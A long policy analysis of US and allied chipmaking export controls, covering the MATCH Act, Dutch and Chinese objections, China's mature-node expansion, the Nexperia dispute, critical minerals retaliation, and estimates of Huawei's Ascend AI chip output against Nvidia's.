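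Michael Baumgartner wants the allies to move "in lockstep" with the United States, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Supporters say this would also be fairer to American toolmakers, which have given up business that their competitors could take. McGuire adds that years of negotiation have failed to close the gaps, and that extraterritorial rules can work. American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rules stopped them from shipping through foreign subsidiaries. But three months is a short time, and American companies are less able to resist Washington than foreign ones are.

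McGuire would also reward cooperation by exempting any ally that fully matches the American rules. He says Washington used this approach to build the export-control coalition against Russia in 2022. But the allies already wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine, and they have no comparable reason to give up a large part of their trade with China. The MATCH Act calls for officials to assess incentives for the allies but doesn't fund any.

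### Objections in The Hague, Brussels and Beijing

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. In November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must decide on its own export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". IO+ reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, would travel to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. The Netherlands refused to license EUV exports and has restricted exports of its more precise immersion machines, so it could consistently accept further controls while rejecting the American deadline.

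Dutch politicians also dispute that the bill would make anyone safer. Parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Finance Minister Eelco Heinen argued ASML's exports would not give China a technological advantage. Heinen is right in the sense that immersion machines will not let China overtake TSMC. But McGuire is mostly concerned about quantity, because the machines let China make more 7 nm chips, which it can use for AI even if better chips exist.

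According to IO+, ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1–1.5 billion a year, but up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, down from roughly 40% in 2024. At an illustrative 30% operating margin, losing the full $9 billion in sales would reduce ASML's profit by $2.7 billion a year. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales too. In the break-even condition, these losses are part of S, the profit on lost sales. Much of S would fall on the Netherlands and Japan, although the United States would decide the policy. A Dutch minister could therefore accept every American claim about the value of a longer lead and still think the Netherlands would lose too much.

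Dutch critics also complain that Washington makes exceptions for its own companies, such as letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Such exceptions make it harder to ask ASML to give up business for national security, though they do not show that the tool controls are wrong.

China regards the bill as an attempt to impose American law on other sovereign states. People's Daily Online, a state outlet, argues that the United States has no monopoly on chipmaking tools and is trying to extend its reach through Dutch and Japanese companies. It predicts that the effort will alienate the Netherlands and Japan while China builds its own industry. On 7 April, five days after the bill's introduction, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against what it considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. China could also restrict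 exports of critical raw materials.

### Withdrawing support from machines already sold

Unlike a ban on selling new machines, a ban on servicing existing ones reduces a rival's current output. It is therefore one of the few measures that could reduce China's domestic chip supply within a year or two, which matters most to people who think the next few years of AI will be decisive.

They also break an existing commercial relationship. A fab that pays tens of millions of dollars for a machine expects years of support, and a supplier that withdraws may be breaking a contract. IO+ reports that Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that do this to comply with foreign sanctions. Obeying American law could then require ASML to break Chinese law. Customers elsewhere might also worry that Washington could one day cut off support for their machines. Blocking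 a sale causes less of this worry because the customer has not yet built a production line around the machine.

The effect on substitution is also different. While ASML services a machine, its owner has good reason not to take it apart, because it is worth more working and the owner wants to keep the service. Once ASML stops, Chinese engineers have less to lose by dismantling machines and a more urgent need to copy the parts. Moolenaar would reply that China is trying to copy them anyway, which is probably true of its best-funded laboratories. A ban would give every affected fab the same reason to help copy them, but the fabs would also lose the foreign engineers they now learn from.

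Washington and its allies might therefore get more from threatening to withdraw service than from withdrawing it. They could offer to keep machines running in older fabs in return for limits or inspections at advanced ones, and the threat would remain credible as long as China needed ASML. The June version of the bill leaves more room for such a bargain, because it requires a licence for servicing without clearly ordering officials to refuse one. But a long negotiation would also give Chinese fabs time to stockpile parts. Even the original deadline gives them five months, and the June version gives them eight to ten.

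## Confinement to older chips, and what China can withhold in return

The original MATCH Act would cut off even the older fabs of China's largest chipmakers. Earlier American policy mostly left China free to make older chips. The CHIPS Act, for example, bars companies that take its subsidies from making chips finer than 28 nm in China for ten years. A rival that keeps only the older markets earns less and learns less about advanced processes, but it may gain power over countries that depend on its chips.

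### What older chips do

Older chips run most of the machines that people don't think of as computers. In a car, they switch the current to motors and lights, read the sensors, and fire the airbags. They also regulate voltage in power supplies, control washing machines, and work in avionics and missiles. Many of them would gain nothing from smaller transistors. A chip that handles hundreds of volts, for example, needs large transistors because high voltage breaks down thin layers.

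In 2023 older chips made up 88% of all chips sold and 40% of their value, according to the legislative news service Legis1's summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). World chip sales that year were about $527 billion, so older chips brought in roughly $210 billion. By the same percentages, the average advanced chip cost 11 times as much as the average older one. The Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, estimates that older chips accounted for about three-quarters of the world's production capacity in 2024.

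AI has added to the demand for older processes, so a company confined to them can still sell to the AI industry. An AI processor and its HBM often sit on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and fabs can make interposers with older processes. *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes a fast-growing market for such work. Each AI processor also needs dozens of simpler chips around it, for example to regulate its power, according to Huxiu's *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (2026).

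Some military chips do not depend on fine printing, so a limit set in nanometres has little effect on them. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that in September 2023 a large Chinese defence manufacturer announced a gallium nitride radar chip with a record power output.

### China's expansion

China's share of the market for 28–65 nm chips rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023, and more than half of the growth in the world's capacity for older chips over those years was in China, according to Legis1. Silverado expected China to install three times as much capacity in 2024–27 as any other country. In December 2024 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into China's targeting of the semiconductor industry and projected that China would have about half of the world's capacity for older logic chips by 2029, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR initiates Section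 301 investigation on China's targeting of the semiconductor industry* (2024).

USTR also claimed that the expansion was artificially lowering prices. Stewart (2025) told a congressional commission in *Sarah Stewart Testimony* that American producers were already losing market share because of overcapacity. Stewart runs Silverado, so she and Silverado are not independent sources.

Low prices can deter investment long before they force any factories to close. A foundry with a gross margin of 30% spends $70 on wafers that it sells for $100. If competition pushes the price down to $80, the margin falls to 12.5%. The existing fab still covers its running costs, but a new one may no longer be worth building. Customers would notice the lack of investment only years later, when the old fabs were full and most of the new ones were Chinese.

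USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), published that December, found that Chinese competition had caused chronic under-investment of this kind. It imposed a new tariff on Chinese chips, on top of an existing 50% tariff, but set the new rate at zero until 23 June 2027. The new tariff also covers only chips imported on their own, not those inside other products such as dishwashers. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Beijing "firmly opposes" the decision and accuses Washington of using tariffs to suppress Chinese industries.

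Several Chinese and Taiwanese foundries then raised prices for older processes by 10% to 45% in 2026, according to Huxiu, because of AI demand and because the largest chipmakers were holding back their older capacity. TrendForce expects the price increases to last into 2027, according to Yicai's *集邦咨询：AI零部件产能排挤、大厂减产加剧，预估晶圆代工成熟制程涨价效应延伸至2027年* (2026). TechNode reports that TSMC has told customers it will charge more for its older processes from January 2027 (*TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027*, 2026). *Second-tier foundries' repair rally lifts margins back to 30%* (Chen and Chen, 2026) found that margins at smaller foundries have recovered too.

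The price rises count against the prediction that a Chinese glut would ruin other producers. They also suggest another reason for under-investment: advanced chips are more profitable. But dependence on China can grow whichever reason applies, because Chinese fabs can take the orders that TSMC no longer wants. In the first quarter of 2026, China's Nexchip overtook Taiwan's Vanguard to become the world's eighth-largest foundry, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nexchip breaks into foundry top eight after AI demand lifts market* (2026).

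China's direct hold on foreign buyers is probably weaker than its capacity suggests. Chinese foundries are full and profitable largely because of Chinese customers, according to *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026). Many of those chips are exported, but inside finished goods. The expansion is also expensive for China. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) reports that CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, has had persistent losses and negative gross margins, meaning it sold its chips for less than they cost to make.

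### Whether the controls caused the expansion

CSIS thinks the controls pushed Chinese money into older chips. A fund with money to spend can still equip a 28 nm fab if it cannot equip a 5 nm one. In January 2023, three months after the BIS rule, the national chip fund and an investor from Wuxi announced that they would put almost $2 billion into a Hua Hong fab in Wuxi that would make older chips.

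USTR's evidence suggests otherwise. USTR counted more than 100 Chinese central and local plans for the chip industry over 25 years, with 170 numerical targets. The last published market-share target was 80% of sales in China and 56% abroad. The CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, offers a more commercial explanation. China spent decades building an electronics industry, with engineers, factories and transport links, and that industry now buys older chips from nearby suppliers.

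The growth in China's older-chip capacity up to 2023 probably came more from China's own plans than from the October 2022 controls. A fab takes three to five years to build, so companies must have started most of the capacity running in 2023 before the controls began. Earlier American pressure may still have played a part, because SMIC announced large 28 nm projects in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin in the two years after it went on the Entity List. The controls also slowed some older production. According to CSIS, SMIC warned in February 2023 that trouble getting key equipment could delay a new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters.

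China's investment in older-chip fabs since 2023 may be a response to the export controls, or Beijing may have made it anyway. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody has separated them. The difference matters because only fabs built because of the controls count as a drawback of confining China to older chips. If Beijing would have built the fabs anyway, relaxing the controls on advanced chips would not reduce their number.

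### Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025, a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia showed how much damage a shortage of simple chips can do. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes diodes, transistors and basic logic chips, many of which cost a few cents. It processes wafers mainly in Hamburg and Manchester, but at the time it packaged about 70% of its European-made chips in Dongguan, in southern China. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024.

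The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 covered any firm at least half owned by a listed company, so Nexperia came under the same restrictions as its owner, Wingtech. The next day the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang a week later. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempt from the rule.

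China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers keep small stocks of parts like Nexperia's and need months to test replacements, even nearly identical ones from another company. By the end of October Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. If a factory builds 1,000 cars a day, each selling for $30,000 and needing one 10-cent transistor, then going without $100 worth of transistors would lose it $30 million of sales a day.

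Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, so the Chinese plant was running short as well. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, Beijing began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place.

A year later the two halves of the company are still fighting. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others in the Netherlands, alleging that they built a separate supply chain in China to compete with it, and has won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU. Wingtech denies the allegation and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

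In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported that Wingtech's shares had by then fallen more than 70% since January. The court's appointees at Nexperia are looking for investors. Wingtech says they have proposed splitting off the Chinese business, but the appointees deny planning this, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

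The Nexperia chips that China withheld were made in German and British fabs, so the case does not prove, as people often claim, that China's hold on older chips is dangerous. China could stop the chips because they were packaged there. The wafer-fab controls do not cover packaging, which had moved to China long before they were imposed. China also acted only after the Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, which was Chinese-owned. The case does show that a chip's price and process generation are almost useless for predicting the harm from losing it. If China's new fabs win a large share of the foreign market for car chips, Beijing could cause a similar shortage without European wafers.

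### Gallium and germanium

China has a stronger hold on some raw materials. It produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium. Refiners get gallium mostly as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, and germanium from zinc ores and coal ash. CSIS calls both rare-earth metals, which is a common mistake. Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride make transistors that can work at higher frequencies or carry more power than silicon ones, so manufacturers use them in phone radios, chargers and military radar. Germanium goes into optical fibre and the lenses of thermal sights, and some fabs add it to silicon to make faster transistors.

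In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on immersion machines, China announced that exporters of gallium or germanium would need a licence. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted HBM, China banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States. Antimony hardens metal in ammunition and is used in flame retardants and batteries. Traders got around the ban, as they do with bans on chips. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months, although neither country mines much antimony.

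### Rare earths and the truce

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep a magnet strong when it gets hot, which matters in the motors of electric cars and the fins that steer missiles. Chipmaking tools use rare-earth magnets in their motors and pumps. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with a compound of yttrium, another rare earth, because it resists plasma.

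In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including those three. President Trump had just announced large new tariffs, so the chip controls were at most part of the reason. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to Ganglani (2026) in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted those restrictions in July after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

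China's rare earth controls were much more closely connected to the chip controls that autumn. On 9 October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule, China added five more rare earths to its controls and copied the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nm or finer, or memory with 256 layers or more. These thresholds resembled those BIS had set for China three years earlier.

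Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi then agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. Trump lowered some tariffs, and Xi promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume soybean purchases and pause the new rare-earth controls. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, so unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies can again buy many goods without a licence, unless another rule applies.

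China's controls on these materials stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Introduced | What China restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, by licence, to all countries | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Ban suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them, by licence | In force |
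| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, refining technology and some battery materials | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China extended the October 2025 suspension on 9 November 2026, the day before it would have lapsed. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave no other details. At the same time, China extended its suspensions of special port fees and of export controls on 16 American organisations, and Washington extended its pauses on the Affiliates Rule and on measures against Chinese shipping. Chinese experts quoted in Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) urged the United States to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

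Ten days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. Beijing objected but did not bring back its suspended controls. On 24 November it also extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, as Xinhua announced in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The two governments may extend the truce when Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

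China can also apply pressure more quietly by approving licences slowly under the rules still in force. AsiaOne reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below where they were before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told the same reporters that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

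### How fast other supplies can grow

Gallium should be the easiest of these materials to replace. The ore is plentiful, and an alumina refinery can add gallium extraction equipment within a few years. In October 2025 the United States and Australia backed a plant in Western Australia designed to make 100 tonnes a year. American factories use only about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, though the country also imports gallium inside wafers and finished chips. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, two years' supply of the metal would cost $40 million, less than one immersion lithography machine.

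Germanium supply is harder to increase, because it depends on how much zinc companies smelt and on whether their ore contains germanium. A smelter will not process more zinc just to get a little more germanium.

The heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, will probably take longest to replace. A new mine often needs ten years or more, and refining is difficult because the elements are so chemically similar that a plant has to repeat the separation step hundreds of times. The Australian company Lynas first produced dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, but in small amounts. In July 2025, the Pentagon bought a stake in the US mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for two lighter rare earths used in magnets. MP plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028.

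The guarantee is meant for private investors, who hesitate to pay for a plant because China can lower its prices once it is built. That hesitation slows all these projects. Japan has dealt with the problem longest. After China held back rare-earth shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan financed Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products to use less rare-earth material. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, but that took roughly a decade. China's chip industry has been replacing foreign etching and deposition tools faster than that, though not lithography machines.

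### What confinement costs

Retaliation enters the break-even condition as T, but it can also reduce the gain from denial. When Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule to get rare earths flowing, it gave up part of the controls' intended effect for at least 14 months. China's leverage has so far blocked one expansion of the controls without removing their core. The October 2022 rule and the December 2024 tool controls survived the truce, and Washington tightened its chip rules again in November 2026.

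China would have some of this leverage even if it were not confined to older chips. It dominated rare earths decades before the United States restricted its fabs, and would still do so if SMIC had every machine it wanted. But the controls gave Beijing a reason to use its position. The gallium licences, the 2024 ban and the October 2025 rules all closely followed restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

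Confining China to older chips might give it leverage it did not have before. Suppose a cut-off of these chips would cost the United States and its allies $100 billion and has a 3% chance of happening each year (both figures are illustrative). The expected cost over six years is $18 billion, which would offset almost half of the $40 billion left over in the earlier example. If only a fifth of China's capacity exists because of the controls, and the danger grows in proportion to capacity, the controls account for just $3.6 billion of that cost. But if Chinese fabs become the only ones still expanding, the danger could grow much faster than their capacity, because buyers would have nowhere else to buy.

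Confinement is therefore inexpensive only while customers can get older chips and materials elsewhere. A government that confines a rival should count the cost of keeping other suppliers in business as part of the policy's cost. For gallium that cost is tiny. For car chips it could mean paying for spare packaging plants and larger stocks, or guaranteeing orders to fabs that would otherwise close. Carmakers can do some of this themselves by approving two suppliers for each part before they need the second.

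China faces a similar tradeoff when it withholds minerals. Each cut-off encourages investment in foreign mines and refineries, and a magnet maker that has found another supplier may not come back. China risks very little by threatening to withhold dysprosium, but it could lose the market if it withheld the metal for several years.

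## How many AI chips Huawei can make

The controls on fabs matter for AI mainly because they limit how many AI processors China can make for itself. Huawei, which sells its AI processors under the name Ascend, designs about 80% of China's output by computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that published a detailed model of Huawei's production in 2026. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, combines two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. Some estimates of Huawei's output count dies and others count finished packages, so their figures for the same 910C production can differ by a factor of two.

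### From wafers to computing power

A finished chip needs both working dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two sets the output:

chips per year = P × the smaller of (12 × W × N × Y / D) and (H / S)

W is the number of wafers a month, N the dies on each wafer, Y the yield, and D the dies in each chip. H is the number of HBM stacks available in a year, S the stacks in each chip, and P the share of chips that survive packaging. Multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each one gives total computing power. A shortage of packaging plants could add a third limit.

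The Ascend 950DT, for example, which Huawei planned to launch at the end of 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and about 143 such dies fit on a wafer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), assumes that SMIC gives Ascend chips at most 20,000 wafers a month. Outsiders do not know SMIC's yield on these dies. As an illustration, Epoch AI uses a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip, and the same defect density would give 35% on a 400 mm² die. The SemiAnalysis analysis expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output.

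| | Processor dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supply in a year | 240,000 wafers × 143 × 35% = 12 million | 2 million × 75% = 1.5 million |
| Needed for each chip | 2 | 4 |
| Enough for | 6 million chips | 375,000 chips |

If 80% of the chips survive packaging, Huawei gets 300,000. Each has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so a year's output equals about 150,000 H100s. Epoch AI's own estimate for 950DTs with Chinese memory is lower, at 240,000, partly because Epoch assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip.

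The guess about yield hardly affects this result, because SMIC's yield could fall to about 2% before dies became scarcer than memory. The lack of EUV still makes each chip weaker and more expensive, but in 2026 the HBM shortage does far more to limit how many of the best Ascends Huawei can make.

Yield probably influenced the design. The 910C's dies measure about 665 mm² each, and at the same defect density only 18% of them would work, or about 14 per wafer. The 950's smaller dies give about 50 working dies per wafer, which is more than twice as much working silicon by area.

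### The dies from TSMC

Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 used dies made by TSMC rather than by Chinese fabs. TSMC could not legally supply Huawei, but it sold roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The dies went into Huawei's Ascend chips, and TechInsights found a TSMC-made die when it took apart an Ascend 910B in October 2024. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. BIS also told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it.

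CSIS put the number of TSMC dies at more than two million. Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million, and they estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, Huawei would have needed fewer than 2.8 million dies for both years, which the TSMC dies alone could have covered. SMIC was making Ascend dies too, but we can infer almost nothing about how many from Huawei's shipments in those years.

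The memory was also foreign. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese buyers acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between BIS's announcement of the HBM control and the deadline for complying with it. The one-month delay let China acquire enough memory for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026.

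### Reconciling the estimates

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, a count of finished chips. Patel and colleagues think the figure is far too low, and it almost certainly is as a count of everything Huawei shipped. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems that each hold up to 384 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

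Kessler's number looks better as an estimate of what China's own fabs could support. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, from 3DTested, reports JP Morgan's estimate that local producers would supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025. Each 910C needs two dies, though 3DTested treats each die as roughly one AI processor. After packaging losses of 20%, those dies would make 240,000 to 260,000 finished 910Cs.

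For 2026, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million sounds similar but counts finished chips:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
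| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's output could rise in 2026, when Patel and colleagues expected it to fall, because Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory. They had considered such memory unsuitable for leading models. They calculated that CXMT's memory would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs that year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM.

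The total for 2026 may still be too high. According to Jiemian News, Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said that the number of 950PRs on the market was not large and that systems built on the 950DT would ship in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If Huawei made half the planned 950PRs and no 950DTs in 2026, its output would be about 805,000 chips, the same as in 2025.

IAPS puts China's domestic production of AI chips in 2026 at only 1–2% of American companies' output, without specifying whether it is counting chips or computing power. The figure can hardly be a count of chips, since Huawei alone makes a quarter as many as Nvidia. It is plausible for computing power if it leaves out chips with foreign memory. The 950PRs and 950DTs with Chinese memory have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Including chips designed by Google, AMD and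 other American companies would lower that percentage, while including those from other Chinese designers would raise it a little. Cambricon has the largest plan among these Chinese designers, described in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for HBM.

Fedasiuk and Torres wrote in July 2026 that Huawei was "on the cusp of producing advanced AI chips by the millions". They seem to mean finished chips, and 1.5 million a year is close enough to make their claim defensible. It is also compatible with the 1–2% figure, because each Ascend is much less powerful than an Nvidia chip. Anyone who takes "millions" to mean that Huawei is about to match Nvidia will be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

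### Ascend chips and Nvidia's

Chip designers measure AI performance in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of calculations a second. A chip can do more calculations a second when each number uses fewer bits, so comparisons have to use the same number format. The table uses 4-bit numbers, which are used mostly to run finished models. Huawei's figures and launch dates come from its own announcements, including Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The 960DT's memory figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

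| Chip | Launch | 4-bit PFLOPS | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | – | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing its answer. Reading the user's prompt takes more calculation and less bandwidth, and Huawei intends the 950PR for that work. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides more than three times as much calculation per dollar as the 950DT, but the same bandwidth per dollar.

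Older comparisons gave smaller gaps. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as the 910C, and McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best. Nvidia has since released faster chips, and its recent designs gain more speed than Huawei's from using 4-bit numbers.

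Huawei has brought the launch of its 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and plans to launch the 960PR in the third quarter, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), as summarised by TrendForce, had forecast that no Huawei chip would beat Nvidia's 2024 H200 before late 2027, and the new schedule makes that forecast out of date. But a launch date does not establish when customers can buy a chip in quantity, as the 950DT shows.

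A faster chip also won't necessarily give China more computing power. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the added speed must come from more silicon in each package. If a chip is twice as fast but uses twice the silicon, each wafer provides the same computing power as before. The 960DT also has twice the memory of the 950DT, so Huawei gets no more computing power from each gigabyte of scarce HBM.

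The best public comparison of electricity use is between whole systems. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system of 384 of its 910C chips draws about 560 kilowatts, roughly four times as much as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has only about 1.7 times the computing power, so each calculation takes more than twice the energy.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Xu said that only large linked systems could overcome the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). Huawei calls these systems SuperPoDs, or supernodes. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets that cover 1,000 square metres. Xu claimed that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, with 56.8 times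 as many processors. By those numbers, each Nvidia processor has 8.5 times the computing power of a Huawei processor. Nvidia was counting each die as a processor at the time, and it puts two dies in each package, so the difference per finished chip is about 17 times.

Thousands of chips share the work of training a large model, and they sit idle while they wait for each other's results. Communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters built from ordinary servers, according to 杨 (2026) in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. Faster links reduce the waiting. Huawei says its technology lets a model use 35% of a 100,000-chip cluster's theoretical computing power, up from 20%, according to 李 (2026) in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. That would add as much usable computing power as having 75% more chips. 杨 reports a larger gain, of 2.75 times, but it comes from Huawei's simulations.

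Linked systems also suit models made of many specialised parts, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer to hold and run. The messages between experts are small, so slower links do less harm.

Chips are harder to connect at full speed when they are farther apart. Within Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, but the speed drops ninefold outside the rack. Huawei's 384-chip system also runs every connection at the chips' full speed, but Huawei cannot maintain this at 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's larger system, a SuperPoD, has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Data moving between distant chips passes through shared switches that can become congested. Programmers therefore have to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to nearby chips,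 using software that is less mature than Nvidia's.

More chips also need more cables, switches and optical parts, all of which use power and can fail. Huawei saved more than 550 kilowatts in the Ascend 960 system by replacing 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 new ones, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*. That is about as much power as the whole 384-chip system uses.

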